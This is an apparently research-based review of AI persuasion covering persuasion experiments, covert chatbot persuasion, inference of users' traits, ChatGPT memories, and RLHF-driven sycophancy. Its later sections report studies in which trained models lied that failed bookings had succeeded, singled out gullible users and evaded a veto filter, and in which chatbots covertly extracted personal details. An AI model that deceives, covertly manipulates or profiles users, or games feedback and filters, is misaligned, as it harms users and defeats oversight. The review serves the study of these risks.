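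Newer models are more persuasive than people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in conversations about British policy issues. The models beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the top performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

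Speed and volume explain most of the models' advantage over human debaters. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

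Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a long list may simply look like a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits the listener. Their data cannot separate these explanations, but if the last is right, a chatbot can make many claims instead of tailoring them. A campaign that can send each voter only one message needs to know which message works best on whom, but a chatbot with room for 37 claims can give both the student and the haulier the fairness argument and the market argument, and let each respond to whichever they like.

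Human persuaders who tried to engage with the other person were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported taking the first approach, relying more on stories, the partner's values or open questions than on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The models' advantage was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups that the researchers examined. People didn't notice much when a persuader got things wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

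Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the consequences outside the laboratory may depend on how often people talk to an AI. Many people talk to an assistant every day, so small nudges could add up.

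### Persuasion that the user does not know about

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated nudges of this kind. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against the participant's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing its purpose. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

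Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

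The result puts a fairly low limit on how much a chatbot can persuade people by waiting for them to raise one political topic and then covertly arguing for its side. It is weaker evidence of how much a hidden argument persuades someone who reads it, because the average presumably includes people who seldom raised the topic. An assistant could also raise the topic itself, or slant its answers on many topics in the same political direction.

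The estimate is also statistically uncertain. If the groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people. An experiment of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one if it adjusts for people's earlier opinions. The true effect of the stealth chatbot could therefore be zero or a few times larger than the estimate. For a company with 100 million users, even one percentage point amounts to a million people.

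Kalla's experiment tests covert persuasion more than covert tailoring. The only personal information his abstract mentions is the participant's prior view, which the chatbot used to decide which side to take. The chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed people in opposite directions, whereas a campaign would want to push everyone in the same direction. The experiment also had no group in which a stealth chatbot used the same arguments on everyone, so it cannot show what knowing the user contributed.

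Adding such a group would have helped little. If tailoring made the stealth chatbot 5% more persuasive, as it did on average in the 2025 conversations, the difference would be 0.0017 standard deviations. Researchers would need more than five million people in each group to detect it reliably without using participants' earlier opinions. An experiment that large is beyond a university but possible for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

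Researchers also have few chances to study covert persuasion of people who have not volunteered. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), for example, examined the tactics of covert AI agents in a field experiment that had ended early.

#### Advice instead of politics

Users may rarely bring up a particular economic policy with a chatbot, but they often ask for help with decisions. They describe their circumstances because they want advice that fits them, and they expect a recommendation. These conversations give an assistant with a hidden goal more opportunities to act on it, and the user supplies much of the information needed for tailoring.

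The subject of the conversation also affects which tactics are useful. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when persuaders argued for assigned positions in conversation, their content-related strategies varied strongly from question to question, while their social strategies and deception barely varied. Two users who get different arguments may therefore have asked about different things, so a fair comparison has to hold the question constant.

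*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial of personalised advice in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no information from earlier sessions, a second group's received summaries of those sessions, and a third group's received a profile that another model had written from a long survey about the participant's personality, life events and hobbies.

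Repeated use had a larger effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Memory and survey profiles had different effects on how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. The trial did not test persuasion toward a hidden goal, but disclosure and receptiveness both matter for it, because disclosure gives an assistant more information to use and people who are more receptive to its advice are easier to steer.

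The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. The 0.43 points that personalisation added to political persuasion would be less than 0.02 standard deviations on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, so the trial could not have detected a benefit that small. Five days is also short compared with the months or years for which people use an assistant.

#### Reading the user's body

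*Sensed but Not Told* tested hidden tailoring by a chatbot whose persuasive goal was open. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets each held four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on changes in the person's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals.

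Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Across all conversations, including those after they learned of the sensing, their opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. The average movement was 0.57 points greater with the data on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 1.07.

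These effects are far larger than those of personalisation in the 2025 political conversations, but it is hard to know what caused them because the chatbot with the data also had instructions to consider the user's state and adapt its tone, which the other chatbot lacked. The data alone may have done little. In an earlier test, judges saw emotional adaptation in 3% of cases when the model had only the data, 15% when it had only the instructions, and nearly 100% when it had both.

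The chatbot with the data and instructions also asked fewer questions. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the other version. A more assertive style might persuade people better without any tailoring. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate, much as Hackenburg and Margetts wrote messages based on false traits. If the chatbot were just as persuasive with the wrong data, its persuasiveness would not depend on the user's own signals.

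The study shows that an assistant can adapt to a user without knowing their party or age. It can use a profile of stable traits to infer what kind of person it is talking to, and it could use signals that change during a conversation to infer which arguments are working. The reward models in the 2025 study had no signals from the user's body, and scored each reply using only the conversation so far and the user's survey answers.

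### From experiments to election campaigns

Chatbots have also persuaded people about real elections. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments in which David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned participants to chatbots that argued for one candidate or another before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, writes that the effects were several times as large as those of typical political ads.

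Chatbots seem to have become more persuasive than campaign ads. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign ads.

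Chatbots can change what people do as well as what they say they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour in experiments that included petition signing. When Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, a good generic message rather than a tailored one.

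Lower cost is another reason to expect campaigns to use chatbots. Simon cites an estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The chatbot itself is nearly free, so most of that money must go toward getting people to talk to it.

Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterms used chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The chatbots draw on campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used one because he wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening. Campaigns could also use the record of each voter's concerns to tailor their persuasion.

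Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign contacted replied to its chatbots, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if the campaign texted 100,000 people, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay that long. Experiments avoid this low response rate by paying people to take part.

Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in experiments has not carried over to the real world, and cites two further kinds of evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations described five, from Russia, China and elsewhere, and none gained a real audience.

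The election results are weak evidence about chatbots. The money went to ads rather than conversations, and polls can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to ads or chatbots. A four-point polling error would hide an AI effect of a fraction of a point. The influence operations are better evidence, but they mostly failed to attract attention, so we learn little from them about what would have happened if people had read the messages. Some of them also used models that are now more than two years old.

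Low reply rates are a better argument, which also applies to tailoring. If everyone who replied to the campaign's texts moved by 3.9 points, the figure for likely Trump voters, the average shift across all 100,000 people would be about 0.07 points. If personalisation added another 0.43 points for each person who replied, the average would rise by less than 0.01 points.

A general-purpose assistant does not have the same problem, because its users come to it. But they come with their own questions, and Kalla's chatbot had little effect even with eight weeks of its users' attention. An assistant is therefore best placed to persuade users when they are already asking about something it has a reason to promote, for example when they ask which candidate to support or which product to buy.

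Knowing the voter may be most useful for writing the first text message when a campaign has to start the conversation itself. If an opening line about diesel prices doubled the share of hauliers who replied, the chatbot could try to persuade twice as many of them. That would be a much larger gain than the 5% from personalising the conversation that follows.

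## How well can an assistant tell who is writing?

In most of the persuasion experiments, participants supplied the facts about themselves, but an assistant usually has to infer them from the user's messages, earlier conversations and details such as the name on the account. Some of its guesses will be wrong, and acting on a wrong guess can make it less persuasive than if it knew nothing about the user.

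### How weak cues combine

Suppose a user in Britain types: "quick one, need to tell my drivers the yard shuts early saturday for the church fete. diesels gone up again so no idling. nothing fancy". He has expressed no political opinion, but he employs drivers, is closing for a church event, and leaves out capitals and apostrophes. Each of these details is slight evidence about whether he leans left or right.

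Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of each revision. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that he leans right divided by the probability that he leans left:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of each cue

A cue's likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is among right-leaning users than among left-leaning ones. In an invented example, 40% of users lean right and 60% lean left, so the starting odds that a user leans right are 0.67. Running a small haulage firm is 2 times as common among right-leaning users, mentioning a church event 1.8 times, and careless typing 1.1 times. For a user with all three cues, the odds become 0.67 × 2 × 1.8 × 1.1 = 2.64, so the probability of leaning right is 2.64 / 3.64, or 73%. The haulage firm, the most informative cue, would by itself have raised the probability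 only from 40% to 57%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the cues are independent within each political group. If people who run small firms tend to be churchgoers whatever their politics, the church fete is weaker evidence about a user who also runs a small firm. Counting overlapping cues as separate evidence makes the assistant's estimate overconfident. Cutting the fete's ratio from 1.8 to 1.2 to allow for the overlap lowers the estimate to 64%.

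A language model has learned from its training text which words and facts tend to go together. Sometimes one cue is nearly enough to infer something about the writer. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

### Style, content and names

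Staab and colleagues took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, labelled each author's traits where they could, and asked nine models to infer them. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It was right about sex 97.8% of the time, relationship status 91.5%, location 86.2%, age 78.3%, education 67.8% and income 62.5%. The work cost about a hundredth of what it would have cost with human labellers.

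These figures overstate how much a model can infer about a typical person. The researchers scored a trait only if they could infer it themselves with fair certainty, which they could for age in 120 profiles and for education in 115. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal facts. GPT-4 was therefore good at finding evidence when the text contained it, but its accuracy for most profiles and most traits is unknown.

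GPT-4's guesses drew on both what people write about and how they write. When Staab and colleagues ran the comments through commercial software that removed places, ages, dates and similar details, its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The remaining text still contained both regional slang and hints in the subject matter, so the test doesn't show how much style contributes on its own.

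A cleaner test keeps the content the same and changes only the dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) did this by rewriting prompts in African American Vernacular English. It also tested first names strongly associated with one race and gender, earlier conversations, and plain statements of identity. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to guess the user's race, it mostly answered "White" unless the prompt stated the race outright, according to a summary in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026). A larger model may infer more from dialect and names, but this result gives little support to the idea that style alone reveals who the user is.

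Stylistic cues have the advantage of almost always being present. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) found slang or other informal language in 98.8% of 250 Twitter profiles, but age or demographic identifiers in only 18.8%. However, a habit that nearly everyone shares has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so observing it barely helps an assistant tell who is writing.

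Content seems to matter more, at least for politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess from people's posts whether they were Democrats or Republicans. It did well with posts about religion, science and health, and worse with posts about sport, music, fashion and films. Some of the telling words, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", were not political in themselves.

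An assistant that can search the web may be able to look the user up. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 access to people's accounts on X. Both models inferred age (four options), gender and socioeconomic status (three options) with over 50% accuracy, but only GPT-4o did so for politics (three options). An assistant can therefore learn more by searching for a name or handle than by guessing from the name or handle itself.

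An assistant can also ask users about themselves. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out where users lived and their age and sex. The users were also simulated, and had instructions not to reveal this information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed 59.2% of these facts correctly.

### Accuracy by trait

An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, which is how often a guesser would be right by always naming the most common group. If 60% of users have a degree, a guesser who always says "has a degree" will be right 60% of the time without reading what users wrote.

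Three 2026 studies allow this comparison with real people's writing. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6, a strong open model from 2026, single conversations between volunteers and chatbots, and obtained guesses for 7,481 conversations. Zaman and Garimella, in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described themselves and had Llama 3.3 70B guess from the rest. Lee and colleagues collected posts by 3,511 Debate.org users and about 2,000 Reddit users.

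| Trait | What the model read | Correct | Base rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Non-political debate posts | 69% | 50% | Lee and colleagues |
| Party | Non-political Reddit posts | 80% | 50% | Lee and colleagues |
| Age | One conversation | 51% | 53% | Neplenbroek and colleagues |
| Age | Full ChatGPT history | 52% | 40% | Zaman and Garimella |
| Education | One conversation | 33% | 60% | Neplenbroek and colleagues |
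| Gender | One conversation | 59% | 50% | Neplenbroek and colleagues |
| Gender | Full ChatGPT history | 76% | 66% | Zaman and Garimella |
| Ethnicity | One conversation | 68% | 73% | Neplenbroek and colleagues |
| Religion | One conversation | 59% | 60% | Neplenbroek and colleagues |
| Country | Full ChatGPT history | 81% | 43% | Zaman and Garimella |

The figures for party are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members it identifies. With two groups of equal size, F1 is usually close to the percentage of guesses that are correct.

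GPT-4o's results for political party are the most useful to a political persuader. They come from text that wasn't about politics, but they depend on having plenty of it. GPT-4o scored 0.61 from one person's Reddit comments in a single non-political forum, and it reached 0.80 only when Lee and colleagues combined its most confident guesses across forums. The people in the study were also easier to classify than most. The Reddit users were popular members of a Republican or a Democratic forum, and the others had chosen to argue with strangers on a debating site. Many assistant users have weaker or more mixed views.

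In a test closer to the real task, Zaman and Garimella had Llama 3.3 infer whether 212 Indian users had voted for the ruling party, the main opposition or another party in 2024. It scored 0.52 using their ChatGPT histories, which is hard to interpret without the base rate but better than its scores using the same people's Google searches (0.46) or the YouTube videos they had watched (0.29).

With less evidence, a model may infer a user's politics from details unrelated to politics. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) includes a reply that attributes a "practical, centrist mindset" to a user who had been careful about the details of a health question. Another reply in the study declined to guess because nothing political had come up.

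**Age.** Given one conversation, Kimi was slightly less accurate than if it had always answered "18 to 34". Llama 3.3 was more accurate with a full history, but it correctly classified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It tended to classify users with contemporary interests as young.

**Education.** Kimi scored 33%, the same as choosing among the three levels at random. Llama 3.3 scored 0.78 for the Indian users, also with three levels, but that would be unimpressive if most of them were graduates. The assistant may not need to guess, however. Before filtering, Zaman and Garimella classified 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information, and about a quarter of those concerned the user's job or education. Only 1.5% of the messages with personal information concerned political views, or about one in 200 of all messages.

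**Personality.** The more hopeful tailoring experiments relied on this trait, but the evidence that a model can infer it is the weakest. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on Reddit comments by people who had stated their Myers-Briggs type, a popular personality classification. For the four personality traits, the classifiers' F1 scores were 0.20 to 0.23 higher than the scores from always guessing the most common group, compared with 0.24 higher for being under 25 and 0.25 higher for being female.

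Those gains are smaller than they look. If the two groups are equal in size, always naming one of them gives an average F1 of 0.33, so the classifiers would have scored about 0.55, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Agarwalla and Sayer had also kept only the more promising combinations of forum and trait. Assistants should do better than such simple classifiers. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) found that GPT-4o became more accurate when it first estimated the user's answers to a personality questionnaire, though it may still be too inaccurate to use.

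#### Why other studies report higher accuracy

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, report that 76.5% of a model's first guesses about users' traits were right after a single conversation. The traits included age, education, region, depression and use of medication. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each user from a profile in a national health survey, with instructions to keep personal information private. However, the percentage covers only the traits the model could infer, and the researchers could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile. Simulated users may also be written as stereotypes. If a model played a 60-year-old widow that way, another model would easily recognise her. Neplenbroek and colleagues observe that inference seems considerably harder in realistic conversations than in synthetic ones.

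Most of these studies also used models well behind the current ones, and larger models generally do better. On Staab and colleagues' test, the smallest version of Llama 2 got 51% right and the largest got 66%. Today's assistants can probably infer more than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 could. But a model can only use the evidence in the conversation, and a request to shorten an email may contain almost none. Kimi K2.6, a recent model, still fell below the base rate for most traits.

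Asking an assistant to guess is also an imperfect way to measure what it can infer, because developers train some models to refuse. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), GPT-4o Mini and Gemini refused to guess an author's traits from a post in 76% to 99% of cases, depending on the trait, while Claude answered in 75% to 99%. The study found little evidence that any of them guessed better than the base rate. A model that refuses to state a user's age may still have picked up signs of it and may respond to them. Researchers can look for such signs in a model's internal workings. Neplenbroek and colleagues did so with two smaller models and found only a little information about users' traits.

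#### Adapting without a label

An assistant can respond directly to the topic of a conversation, so it may not need to decide what kind of person is writing. Neplenbroek and colleagues added the same questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics to thousands of earlier conversations. Where a model's recommended salary differed significantly between groups of users, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged only $342, while the gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation was generally the best predictor of the answer. For example, discussing luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and discussing job hunting lowered it.

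The topics people raise still reflect who they are to some extent. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. Similarly, an assistant that responds to the haulier's mention of diesel with the argument about regulation could be right about what interests him, even if it would have guessed his vote wrong.

### What ChatGPT keeps about its users

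An assistant with memory can accumulate cues over months. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that this helps with some traits more than others. When Llama 3.3 had a user's full history instead of only the first 5%, its accuracy rose from 73% to 76% for gender, from 43% to 52% for age, and from 59% to 81% for country.

ChatGPT also saves some of what it learns about a user as short notes, called memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied these memories in data that 80 regular users in the United States and Europe had requested from OpenAI and donated. The data contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users.

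Dash and colleagues searched the messages that triggered each ChatGPT memory for wording such as "remember" or "note that", and found an explicit request in only 4% of cases. ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT may save details that could be useful later, but should not save sensitive information, such as race, religion or health, unless the user asks.

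Some sensitive information got through anyway. Dash and colleagues classified the memories using the definitions in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law:

- 28% of the memories contained personal data, such as a name or facts about the person's economic or social identity.
- 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, which include health, religion, ethnicity and political opinions. Health appeared in 61% of these.
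- 54% of participants had at least one memory in a specially protected category, and 35% had one about their health.

These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o did the classifying. On a sample of 100 memories, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time.

Dash and colleagues also found psychological information in 52% of the memories, including people's goals, beliefs and emotions. One example records that the user fears failure, especially when making big career decisions. This kind of detail might be more useful to a persuader than the user's age or party, and Teeny and Matz thought the early tailoring experiments lacked it. It is also fairly reliable, since 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. Users can read and delete these memories, but not a guess the assistant makes in the middle of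 a reply.

### What a wrong guess costs

Two experiments measured the effect of writing a charity appeal for the wrong person. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed 658 Americans, and later another 642, six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer research charities. People wrote half of the posts, and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Each participant could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

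Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and others were falsely personalised, meaning they suited someone quite different. For instance, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post aimed at young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

Readers found GPT-4.5's posts less persuasive when they were falsely personalised. In the second experiment, they rated these posts 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.94 for its generic posts and 4.93 for its correctly personalised ones. The falsely personalised posts also did worse than the generic ones in the first experiment. When human writers falsely personalised their posts, it made no significant difference to the ratings, perhaps because they had adapted their posts less.

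Donations, by contrast, were barely lower for falsely personalised posts than for generic ones in the second experiment. Falsely personalised posts by people and GPT-4.5 together received an average of 11.0% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 13.7% for correctly personalised ones. Correct personalisation therefore helped in that experiment, but it brought no significant gain in donations in the first. For GPT-4.5's posts alone, neither experiment found a significant difference in donations between falsely personalised and generic posts.

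How accurate a persuader has to be depends on both the gain and the loss. Suppose that a message based on a correct guess does better than the generic one by *g*, that a message based on a wrong guess does worse by *l*, and that the persuader guesses correctly with probability *a*. The average advantage of tailoring is *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*, which is positive only if

*a* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

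Caffier and colleagues' second experiment gives very different answers for different outcomes:

| Outcome | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, all posts (% of bonus) | 2.6 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Likes and dislikes, GPT-4.5's posts (−1 to 1) | 0.03 | 0.19 | 86% |
| Rated persuasiveness, GPT-4.5's posts (1 to 7) | −0.01 | 0.39 | Tailoring never pays |

Several of these gains and losses are too small to distinguish from zero, so the thresholds are rough. A charity would care most about donations, and for those it could tailor on almost any guess about the reader. A campaign that relied on likes and shares would need to identify people more accurately than the models in these studies usually could. In Hackenburg and Margetts' political experiment, even correct targeting brought no gain on average, so no level of accuracy would have been enough.

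In the carbon tax example, switching from the fairness argument to the market argument gains 2 points with a haulier and loses 4 with a student, so the assistant should switch only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the user is a haulier. Suppose it treats the user with the church fete as a haulier if he leans right and as a student otherwise. Its 73% estimate that he leans right is then high enough to justify switching. Correcting for the overlap between the firm and the church lowers the estimate to 64%, so the assistant should keep the fairness argument.

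A persuader can avoid much of the loss by tailoring only when it is confident and sending everyone else the generic message. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. Its F1 was about 0.5 for the least confident guesses, no better than chance, and above 0.8 for the most confident. Tailoring for fewer people also limits the gain. Suppose an assistant were 80% sure of each guess that a user was a haulier, made that guess for 30% of its users, and was unsure about the rest. Switching arguments would add 0.8 points for that 30%, or 0.24 points averaged over all users, about a quarter of what perfect knowledge would add.

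A model's confidence in its guess about a user is a poor guide to accuracy when the guess relies on a stereotype. Llama 3.3 tended to take technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It classified 165 of the 360 women in Zaman and Garimella's study as men, and identified only 53% of the Pakistani users as Pakistani. If a female engineer in Lahore asked such a model technical questions in fluent English, each one would make it more certain that she was an American man.

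Most mistakes would probably reduce persuasiveness less than those in the charity experiments, where a falsely personalised post could be wrong about the reader's age, gender, politics and religion all at once. An assistant that gets only the age wrong may still choose a suitable argument, and it can adjust once the user replies.

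## What would make an assistant act on its guess?

An assistant's guess about a user matters only if something in its training or instructions makes its answers depend on that guess. Five things could do this, but only some also give the assistant a conclusion to persuade the user of.

| Route | Goal it supplies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on raters' preferences | A high score | Accommodation |
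| Training on users' own feedback | Approval from this particular user | Accommodation, plus persuasion where changing what the user does earns a better rating |
| An operator's hidden instruction | Whatever the operator wants | Tailored persuasion |
| The developer's own policy | Whatever the developer wants | Tailored persuasion, if the policy favours a conclusion |
| Memory with an instruction to personalise | None | Accommodation |

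### How ratings teach a model to agree

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how the usual training on human ratings, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make a model more agreeable. It happens in three steps:

1. Raters choose between two answers to a message that implies a false belief, which one answer endorses and the other corrects. They may choose the endorsement because it seems kinder, or because they share the belief.
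2. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, *r*. In the standard formula, the probability that answer A beats answer B is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)). If agreeing answers win 60% of the time, the reward model has to score them about 0.41 higher.
3. The developer trains the assistant's model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its original behaviour. Ideally, this multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number *β* represents how hard the training pushes.

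Suppose the model originally endorsed the false belief 30% of the time, and all answers that agree with the belief get one score while all answers that correct it get another. With *β* = 1, the model now endorses the belief 39% of the time. With *β* = 5, it does so 76% of the time, although raters preferred agreement in only 60% of comparisons.

Training of this kind can only amplify answers that the model already gives sometimes, so it has nothing to amplify when the model is sure of a fact and never endorses the error. Political questions probably give it more to amplify, because a model can answer them in many defensible ways.

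Strong preferences also count for more than mild ones. If raters favour the agreeing answer 55% to 45% in nine pairs and reject it 95% to 5% in a tenth, the reward model will, on average, score the correcting answers higher.

Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, choosing from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

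Training on raters' scores leads to accommodation because raters reward agreement with whatever the user seems to believe. They also score the answer without checking whether it changed anyone's mind, so the training does not directly reward persuasion.

An assistant can agree with a belief the user never states, since users can reveal beliefs through tone or over several messages. One remedy is to reduce the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer agrees only through what it emphasises or leaves out.

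### Training on users' own feedback

Developers can also train a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are free and plentiful, but they come from the person the model is responding to, so the model can learn what pleases different kinds of user. A paid rater who scores someone else's conversation is harder to target, because the model usually has no information about that rater.

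*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, then repeated the process with the new version.

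Within a few rounds, the model had learned to do harmful things for better ratings. When users asked political questions, it inferred their opinions from the wording and agreed strongly, even with extreme views. When a booking tool failed, the model claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards.

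In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then had the model act as a therapist and made only some users "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to target them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The model could recognise gameable users from background notes, similar to an assistant's memories, that hinted they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In another experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes hinted at gullibility. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out from the conversation who was gameable, it behaved harmfully in 75% of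 conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into each round. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Those higher scores could falsely reassure a developer.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto the harmful ones before the model trained on them. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that trained the model against the vetoed replies. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, and the filter often missed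 this.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also detected little. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before, and models trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

The experiments show that targeting can emerge from this kind of training, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. The users were simulated, and some of the settings were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour. There is some evidence of the same pressure in deployed products. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a lapse in its models' behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

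Training on user feedback does give the model a goal of its own, which is to get good ratings. This training led to persuasion in the booking and advice settings because ratings improved when users changed their plans. On political questions, users gave better ratings when the model agreed with them, so it learned to agree. Such training would teach an assistant to persuade both the student and the haulier to support the carbon tax only if people gave higher ratings after it changed their minds.

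### Instructions from operators and developers

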